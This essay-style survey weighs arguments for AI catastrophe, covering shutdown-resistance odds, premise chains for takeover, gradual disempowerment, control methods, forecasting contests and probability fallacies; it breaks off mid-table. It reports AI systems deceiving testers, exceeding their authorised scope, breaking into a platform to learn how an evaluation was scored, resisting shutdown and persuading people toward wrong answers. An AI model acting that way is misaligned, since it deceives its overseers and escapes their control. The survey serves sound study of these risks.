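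A hypothetical warehouse robot can end its shift switched off or in any of nine rooms, and it prefers one of these ten outcomes. In nine of the ten possible cases, it prefers a room and so has a reason to resist being switched off. The weights below are invented.

| Measure | Weight on "off" | Weight on each room | Chance that the robot resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten goals equally likely | 10% | 10% | 90% |
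| Training that rewards switching off on request | 91% | 1% | 9% |

Both rows contain the same goals, most of which favour resistance. The first row isn't neutral either. Someone who sorted the goals into two kinds, wanting to be off and wanting to be on, and treated the kinds as equally likely would get 50 percent. Belrose and Pope make this objection to any rule that spreads probability evenly, since the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

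The probability that an AI has a particular goal depends on how often its training method produces that goal, however many goals are possible. If a developer trained 1,000 robots from different random starting points and 90 resisted being switched off, 9 percent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next robot would resist. The figure might be 99 percent if the training rewarded only finished work, because a robot that had been switched off would get no reward.

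First principles give a developer reason to check whether training rewards an AI for staying on, but they can't show how likely harmful aims are. Nobody can train 1,000 superintelligences and count how many have such aims, so any estimate has to extrapolate from weaker systems, which may have fewer chances to gain power and be less able to recognise a test. This evidence is too weak to support either MIRI's "very likely" or a confident claim that the aims will be harmless.

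### Unintended behaviour in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which concerned staying within its authorised scope and reporting its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). In another incident, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's August 2026 investigation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the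 evaluation was scored.

This is good evidence for the third step of the argument. OpenAI wanted a model that was honest and stayed within its instructions, had tests for both, and still produced one that was worse than the last. Thorstad expects goals to go astray less often as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. That may be true in the long run, but Astra shows that a newer model can be worse than the one before it. It is reassuring, though, that the tests caught the problem before release.

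The evidence about lasting goals is much weaker. A model that exceeds its authority to finish a task, or tries to find out how an evaluation is scored, could have an aim that ends with the task. Such an aim can still do harm, especially if the task is long or many agents share it, but it isn't a plan for the future of the world. Ngo would count repeated deception as clear evidence about more intelligent AIs. Astra's results are a step towards that, but poor scores on a company's tests could come from either bad habits learned in training or a settled purpose. A lasting goal would be easier to recognise if the same aim appeared in unrelated tasks, survived a change of instructions, and led the model to give up success at its current task.

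Passing such tests would be less informative than failing them. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have bad aims, and a company's tests catch 15 of those and pass all the others. The company releases the 85 that pass, of which 5, or about 6 percent, have bad aims. That is a large improvement on 20 percent, but the tests cannot detect the bad aims of those five. If the company retrains the 15 failures until they pass, some may end up with better aims, but others may only learn to behave well during tests.

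## Whether capability becomes power over people

An AI with bad aims that gets past its developer's tests can still do only what its situation allows. A system that could run an electricity grid better than any engineer has no power over the grid until somebody connects it or it breaks in. To get from "much more capable than people" to "able to overpower humanity", the argument needs four more premises:

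1. Access: the AI can reach the computers, money, machines or people it would have to act through.
2. Resources: it can get enough computing, energy and equipment, and keep them.
3. Coordination: its copies, or several AI systems, work with each other against people.
4. Failed defence: people don't stop it, even with other AI to help them.

### Dung's argument for disempowerment

The philosopher Leonard Dung has tried to make the whole case explicit. His argument has five premises, and its conclusion is that humanity will permanently lose control of its future by 2100:

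1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build such AI, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. Some of that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it is capable of this and tries, it will succeed.

Disempowerment includes extinction, but people could also survive and live as chimpanzees do now, with no say in the conditions that a more powerful species sets for them.

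Dung expects people to build AI capable of disempowering humanity because the rewards are large and rivals find it hard to agree to abstain. He expects some of it to be misaligned, because alignment is a hard technical problem and many developers may attempt it, and he expects misaligned AI to try to disempower humanity because of instrumental convergence. His last premise, that the AI would succeed if it tried, is true almost by definition, because he calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, just as Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess whenever Carlsen tried. The premise about what people will be able to build therefore includes every assumption about access, resources and defence.

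Dung supports that premise mainly by comparison with other mammals, much like Ngo's "second species" argument. But in Dung's version the AI would not have to be superintelligent. He thinks superiority in fields such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion might be enough. He adds that AI systems work quickly, never tire and communicate almost instantly, and that the chips needed to train one can run hundreds of thousands of copies. People may also hand over control of important infrastructure to AI systems. Companies have already connected language models to the internet, and a hostile system with that access might spread copies of itself so that nobody could simply switch it off.

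The comparison with mammals overlooks that people facing a hostile AI might have other AI on their side, whereas chimpanzees had no allies as clever as people. So whether a system is "capable" in Dung's strong sense depends on the rest of the world as well as on the system. A system that could overpower the world of 2026 might fail in 2060 if networks are better guarded by then.

Having many developers also makes it more likely that at least one system is misaligned, but it provides other systems that could defend against that one. Suppose 20 developers each build a powerful system, and each system independently has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, but on average 19 of the 20 are not misaligned. Those 19 help only if they are about as strong as the misaligned one and their owners use them for defence. Having many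 developers helps much less if they all use the same flawed training method, because then the systems may go wrong together.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people partly because they needed people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do this work more cheaply, a company that replaces its staff gains on its rivals, and so does a state that automates its army. Each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer that everyone stopped. As institutions need people less, strikes and protests lose their force, and what institutions do drifts away from what people want. These changes can reinforce each other, for example when highly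 automated companies spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them.

On this route people grant the access themselves, usually for sensible reasons, so there is no attack to defend against. The AI also need not be dramatically misaligned, since every system could be doing exactly what its owner asks.

Governments that live on oil money are a partial precedent. Some need little tax from their citizens and have given them little say in government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so people can lose some economic importance without losing political power, though Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run it. The hardest part of the argument to establish is that the loss would be permanent. Voters who disliked the change could tax or ban some of the automation, and they would probably have years to notice it. Kulveit and colleagues'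 argument depends on people being unable to reverse course by the time most of them want to.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor directly dispute the step from capability to power. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They say AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

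Narayanan and Kapoor think people should worry about power rather than "intelligence". Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but tools have made people vastly more powerful. They regard AI as another tool, and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who work with its help. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning, and they reject the idea that human labour will become superfluous. They expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI.

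The comparison with people who have AI's help is less reassuring than it sounds, because any gain in AI also counts as a gain for people with AI. AI can therefore never pull ahead in this comparison, even if the people contribute nothing. In chess, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years, but today the person adds nothing. An office in which AI made every decision and a person signed the forms would still count as "people with AI".

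They argue that change will be slow because four stages separate a discovery from its effects on society. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides of a talk based on the essay.

| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example | What can slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Experiments, computing |
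| Innovation | Companies build products with it | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable |
| Early adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Individuals creating simple apps | Cost, training, trust |
| Adaptation | Organisations, habits and laws change to suit it | Extreme personalisation | Rules, contracts, old ways of working |

Adaptation is often the slowest. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange buildings and work that had been organized around steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades as well.

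This is why they think self-improving AI would not change their conclusion. An AI that redesigns itself speeds up invention, but doing so does not give it a factory, a medical licence or a government's trust. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits to the power of AI "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

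That is true of a better design, but external limits differ in how well they withstand greater capability. A clinical trial takes time however clever the drug's designer is. A password or a suspicious bank clerk is also outside the AI, but a system that is better at hacking or deceiving people is more likely to get past them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access without anyone granting it. The words "and should be" also make the limits partly a recommendation by Narayanan and Kapoor, which is not evidence that people will follow it.

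Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that control has to wait for researchers to solve alignment. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so training the model to refuse bad requests will never be enough, and email filters and bank checks have to catch the fraud. They don't propose having a person approve every action either. If each approval takes a minute, an AI that takes 1,000 actions an hour needs 17 people to watch it. They expect the supervisors either to approve everything without checking or to lose out to a less careful competitor.

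*AI as Normal Technology* instead proposes methods engineers already use for other complex systems. Under "least privilege", an AI gets only the access its present task requires. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when something looks wrong, as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. Auditors and monitoring software check for problems, and in some cases engineers can prove mathematically that a program stays within set bounds. Several of these methods would restrain an AI whatever its aims. They work less well against a system that can find flaws in them, and people have to keep using them even when they are inconvenient.

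Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI will have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. This would screen out a system that interprets its instructions too literally, but perhaps not one that behaves well until it has the access it needs for its own goals.

They limit their claim by calling the picture a median outcome and attaching no probabilities to it, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after the advanced AI they describe. Because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability, they see no need to look further ahead. A reader could therefore accept their account of the next couple of decades and still agree with Dung about 2100.

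### Copies, speed and the incentive to grant access

The most direct reply is that AI can be copied and works fast, advantages that Dung lists. Organisations adapt slowly partly because each person has to learn new skills separately, which copies of a trained AI don't have to do. This matters most in work that software can do from start to finish, and much less where the delay comes from building, testing or getting permission.

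AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it, whereas electric motors could not rewire a factory. It can write the software that connects it to a company's old databases, explain to staff how it works and draft the documents a regulator asks for. But someone still has to decide to adopt it and take responsibility for the result. And although programmers write more code with AI, the amount of finished software has so far risen much less.

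Critics also point to the pressure to grant access. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects profits and the race between the United States and China to overcome many of the obstacles to using AI. Responding to scenarios such as *AI 2027* in a Carnegie Endowment episode, Kapoor said that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield real power. He also said that current systems were not on track to become generally intelligent. The results of 2026 have made that claim harder to defend, but his point about choices does not depend on it.

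Both sides can be right, because people may choose to grant the access. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This holds for mistakes that cost the company money. A company has less reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on others, and polluting industries show that normal technologies have this problem too. Their argument works best where regulators are strict or the user bears the consequences of errors, as in aviation, and worst inside an AI laboratory or an army.

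Proponents of the catastrophe argument often add that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each independent attempt to break into a network has a 0.1 percent chance of success, ten attempts have about a 1 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand have a 63 percent chance. Attackers that are cheap to run and never tire can therefore get in without being more skilled. To take lasting control of a country, though, an AI would have to succeed many times, keep what it had won, and stay hidden or survive the response. Because this would take a long time, the defenders may also need to catch it only once.

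### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that people can already check. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Their reason, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, is that both tasks have a high "irreducible error". They think chance decides so much that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible.

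The Brier score, which many forecasting contests use, shows what such a limit looks like. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If each of a set of events has a 90 percent chance, a forecaster who says 90 percent scores on average

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

and one who says 85 percent scores 0.0925. A superintelligence with the same information could not get below 0.09, and the person who was five points out is already very near it.

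With better information, though, someone might sort the same events into near-certain and near-impossible ones, and score close to zero. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports results with the question of whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. A mind that understood AI and economics well enough might know nearly everything relevant to the jobs question.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

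| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap between the bot and professional teams. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time. Based on that p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the ten best bots.

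The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to people and bots. An AI came third in spring 2026, and forecasters on the site gave bots a 15 percent chance of winning the summer cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the best human by 661 points to 621. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. Luck can strongly affect a contest of fifty questions, so the win is better evidence that bots have joined the top group than that they lead it.

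A third comparison, ForecastBench, measures AI systems against superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, its organisers extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and the superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting the scores for question difficulty.

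Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that nobody has yet given superforecasters and AI the same questions at the same time, least of all in geopolitics. His company, Good Judgment, certifies superforecasters, so he has a stake in the answer, but he is right about ForecastBench. The objection is weaker against Metaculus's head-to-head contest, although he points out that the professionals in it are not Good Judgment's superforecasters.

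Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different weakness. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the entrants receive the market's price. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, so an entrant could rank highly by staying close to it.

So far the results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI has caught up with the best people but has not clearly passed them, as one would expect if people were near the limit. The results would look the same, though, halfway through a steady rise in AI's ability. The July post on Astral Codex Ten says that a year should give a good idea of which explanation is right, and that two years should settle the matter.

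Superforecasters were not near the limit in forecasting AI itself, since experts did better than they did in the 2022 tournament. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives a recent example. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the famous mathematical problems known as the Millennium Problems by the end of the year, but AI had solved one by November.

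An AI that is only as accurate as human forecasters can still bring power if it is cheaper. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI forecaster answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. The founder of one forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is compatible with nobody beating the market price across all of ForecastBench, because a bettor can pick the badly priced markets. He said he could not repeat the gain, which at the same proportion would have brought in more than $100 billion. His AI had already taken most of the easy money, and rivals with similar AI were competing for the rest. The capability turned into resources until it ran into limits outside the system, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

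An AI planning to gain power would also need to predict what people would do if it took one step instead of another. AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about 2025. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought it was still behind the top superforecasters and expected it to improve gradually.

### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because no researcher should try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. Most experiments measure changes of opinion instead. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. They reported in 2025 that when GPT-4 was given a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. That counts against the idea that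 humans are generally better at arguing, but changing someone's view on a public issue is different from getting them to act against their own interest.

An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, also from 2025, comes closer. People earned money for correct answers on a quiz, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards particular answers, some of them wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive than they were, even when it argued for wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less.

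This goes against the prediction on a small scale. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but were not trained professionals, and losing part of a quiz bonus is much less serious than handing over one's savings or a company's passwords. People may also be more careful when more is at stake. But both experiments used models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to how persuasive the best systems have become.

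Experience outside the laboratory is mixed. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. They also acknowledge that harm from chatbots that flatter their users, including what people call "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise. Those chatbots had no plan to harm anyone, yet some users trusted them against their own interest. An AI that did have such a plan might not need to out-argue a trained negotiator if it could reach millions of people and keep talking to the few who were most easily led.

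### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyberattacks test both the attacker's ability to gain access and the defender's ability to prevent it. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

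Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly claim this as support, because attackers became much more capable and ordinary measures such as installing updates and limiting access were still enough to stop them. The finding also fits their preference for resilience, which means withstanding harm and recovering from it, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands.

But the number of attacks rose, because many organisations do not follow good practice. At the earlier figure of 0.1 percent per attempt, ten attempts give an attacker about a 1 percent chance of breaking in. If the attacker's costs fall by 99 percent, the same money buys a thousand attempts, and the defender would have to make each one about a hundred times less likely to succeed to keep the overall chance at 1 percent. A large bank might manage that with its own AI, but a small hospital with one overworked technician probably could not.

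These cases also involved people using AI to steal or disrupt, with models that anyone could obtain. They show how well today's defences work against more attacks of a familiar kind. An AI that could discover new kinds of attack would be harder to defend against, because the standard advice is based on known ones.

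## How the premises combine into a probability

The best-known attempt to turn the argument for AI catastrophe into a single probability is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He gave each of six premises a probability and multiplied them. All six concern the world by 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers should live to see whether he was right.

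The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It makes plans to reach objectives and understands what it could gain from power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
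|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
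| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 20 percent doubt about incentives comes mostly from the chance that collections of specialised programs could do the work without any one of them planning strategically. Carlsmith was least sure how to judge the third premise. He expected tests to expose many dangerous systems, and thought a system would deceive its testers only under fairly particular conditions. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. He had not thought much about the sixth premise.

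In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent, without publishing new figures for the premises. Modest changes are enough to double the total. For example, if the first five figures become 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, the product is 10.4 percent. Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

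Progress in AI since 2021 bears most directly on the first premise, that powerful AI is coming. But a reader who is now certain of that premise and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets only 7.9 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher must also disagree with him about at least one other premise.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right, because every future that contains both events also contains the break in relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so it made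 the story more convincing even though it made it less probable. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A vivid account of an AI takeover can lead readers to the same mistake. A reader who finds each scene of *AI 2027* believable may conclude that the whole sequence is likely. Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

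People also misjudge combined probabilities when no story misleads them. The blog Farnam Street quotes a 1974 passage in which Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it enough. A plan with seven independent stages, each with a 90 percent chance of success, has only a 48 percent chance of working, but most people would guess a figure much closer to 90 percent.

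Writing out the premises and multiplying is a good remedy for both errors. Unfortunately, it can also produce the opposite one.

### Why a long list of stages can make it seem too unlikely

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2 percent. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him a 74 percent chance, and he won the nomination.

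Yudkowsky uses this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to describe three mistakes people make when they multiply probabilities. They give a later stage the probability it seems to have today, not the one it would have if every earlier stage had happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so somebody who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A reader commenting on the reviews of Carlsmith's report pointed out that capping ten near-certain factors at 99 percent each is enough to pull an estimate down to about 90 percent.

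Silver's forecast illustrates the first mistake. If a candidate unexpectedly wins the early contests, he probably has some appeal that the forecaster missed, and that appeal should help him in the later ones. But this is one case, and Yudkowsky chose it after the forecast had gone wrong. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's many-stage estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) works. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy, which is reasonable because one failed forecast can't show whether multiplying stages usually does worse than guessing the total directly.

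Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's 5 percent in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He observes that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two.

The blog post *The Basic Case For Doom* sets out four premises and notes that assigning 50 percent to each would give 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. The author's own estimates are 50, 60, 30 and 70 percent, which multiply to 6.3 percent. The author may well be right, but the closeness of the two results should make a reader ask how much information the four estimates contain.

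Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is 4.6 percent, so halving the number of premises did not raise his estimate. This is a weak test, because he was used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. Soares ran a better test on himself, though not quite intentionally. His quick figures for Carlsmith's three premises were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which give 77 percent. For the six premises he got 69 percent, even though he was guarding against the problem.

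The extra stages therefore lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points, while his and Carlsmith's estimates differed by more than 70 points. The number of stages explains little of that gap, and most of it comes from disagreements about AI itself, as Soares accepts.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thinks each argument divides naturally into a certain number of parts, and that finding them takes judgement. He sees at least three in this one: AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. A person could easily be confident of one and doubt another.

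### Premises that are true or false together

Suppose an argument has three premises and each has a 50 percent chance of being true. If they are unrelated, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. Now suppose that all three depend on how well governments and companies handle dangerous technology. In half of the possible worlds they handle it badly, and each premise is 90 percent likely. In the other half they handle it well, and each is 10 percent likely. Every premise still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three are true is

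0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

or 36.5 percent, nearly three times as high.

Multiplication gives the right answer here too, provided each later figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true. If the first premise is true, we are probably in a badly run world, and the chance of the second rises from 50 to 82 percent. If both are true, the chance of the third is 89 percent. The product 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again 36.5 percent. The difficulty is psychological, because a forecaster has to imagine having already been surprised once or twice and then judge the next premise with that knowledge.

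Carlsmith suggests making a common cause like this a separate premise. His candidates include a very fast rise in AI's abilities, general incompetence in how the world responds, and Yudkowsky being right about most of these questions. But he doubts that all the premises are correlated. For instance, how hard it is to align an AI seems to have little to do with how soon people can build one.

The same event can also support one premise and weaken another. A trillion-dollar disaster would show that AI systems were seeking power, but it might also frighten people into stopping them, which would make the fifth premise less likely. Soares expects no such response, noting that the coronavirus pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling but also mentions the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear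 accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares adds that the world may never get such a warning, because few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise for this reason. Raising its probability from 40 to 80 percent would double his total.

Correlation has the opposite effect when only one of several things has to happen. In the example with three premises, the chance that at least one is true is 87.5 percent if they are unrelated, but 63.5 percent if they share the common cause. This matters for arguments that disaster is the default. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which Soares posted under the name So8res, lists more than a dozen things that have to go right for humanity to survive, and puts the chance of ruin above 90 percent. If any one failure is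 enough, a long list makes ruin look nearly certain, just as Silver's list made Trump's nomination look nearly impossible.

Soares anticipates this objection. He agrees that the items are correlated, mainly because they depend on how competent humanity is, and that a longer list cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. His confidence therefore comes mostly from his judgement of humanity's competence, which he supports with the response to the pandemic. A reader of the post noticed that the list also assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat everyone else. This is the premise about power, which many critics would dispute first.

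In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares gives a shorter argument of this kind, in which humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes the problem seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which Soares says are not his own figures, the chance of meeting all three is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three. If it had even a 40 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.40, or 53.5 percent. The result can therefore depend more on whether the conditions are necessary or only helpful than on their probabilities.

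### Several routes to the same harm

Engineers who study nuclear power stations use fault trees as a standard way to combine the possible causes of an accident. They put the accident at the top and work down through its causes, using an AND gate where all of them must occur and an OR gate where any one is enough. An event tree, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, runs the other way, starting from a first failure and following what happens as each safety system works or fails.

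Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Six conditions must all hold near the top:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Somebody builds the first self-improving AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
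6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

So far this looks like Carlsmith's chain. But most of the alternatives lie further down. The first self-improving AI could be a general one, a specialist in AI research, a system partly modelled on the brain, or a complete simulation of a brain. Any of these would satisfy the second condition. If four independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

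1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

A condition can therefore be likely even though each way of meeting it is unlikely. A critic who rules out one of the four ways in this example lowers the probability only from 59 to 49 percent.

Barrett and Baum did not put numbers in their tree because they thought the quantities too uncertain. They were also unsure of the logic in some places, where they drew gates marked "AND/OR?". Their description of how containment could fail joins the same two failures with "or" in one sentence and with "and" in the next. Suppose an AI has two independent safeguards, each with a 30 percent chance of failing. If both must fail before it becomes dangerous, the risk is 9 percent. If one failure is enough, the risk is 51 percent. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should put the risk at 30 percent. Much better measurements of each safeguard would not make up for a mistake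 about whether one failure is enough.

A tree without numbers helps people see what they have left out, but it doesn't show them what to do first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for choosing between safety measures or deciding how much risk to accept.

Carlsmith's single chain misses some routes, so he calls his estimate a lower bound. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. A system that did not meet his definition might still seek power. He would add only a percentage point or two for these routes, because he thinks nearly any scenario in which an AI seizes power must include most of his premises. He leaves out misuse by people and forms of misalignment that do not involve seeking power. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit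 and colleagues describe would also mostly fall outside his total.

The figure is also a lower bound only if the six probabilities are not too high. Adding routes to an outcome is as easy as adding stages, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the corresponding error. Twenty independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would make an outcome 88 percent likely, so somebody who wants a high figure can reach it by adding routes that seem too uncertain to rule out.

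### Which premise moves the estimate most

Because Carlsmith multiplies his six figures together, halving any one of them halves the total. But some figures are more uncertain than others, and those can change the total more. Suppose a reader thinks the sixth figure, which Carlsmith puts at 95 percent, could be anywhere from 90 to 98 percent, and the third, which he puts at 40 percent, could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. With the other figures unchanged, varying the sixth moves the total only between 4.9 and 5.3 percent, while varying the third moves it between 1.3 and 10.3 percent.

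How much an uncertain premise can change the total depends on the ratio between its highest and lowest believable values, not the number of percentage points between them. A premise that might be 1 or 10 percent can change the total tenfold, but one that might be 90 or 99 percent can change it by only a tenth. So the premise that matters most to an estimate is the one with the widest proportional uncertainty. That premise is the weakest in one of the three senses of the word, though it may not be the least probable.

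Real disagreements follow this pattern. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's draft, and he collected the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad were at opposite ends of the range of reviewers' estimates. Superforecasters later judged the same premises, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their judgments.

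| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 77% | 75% | 1.03 |
| Strong incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
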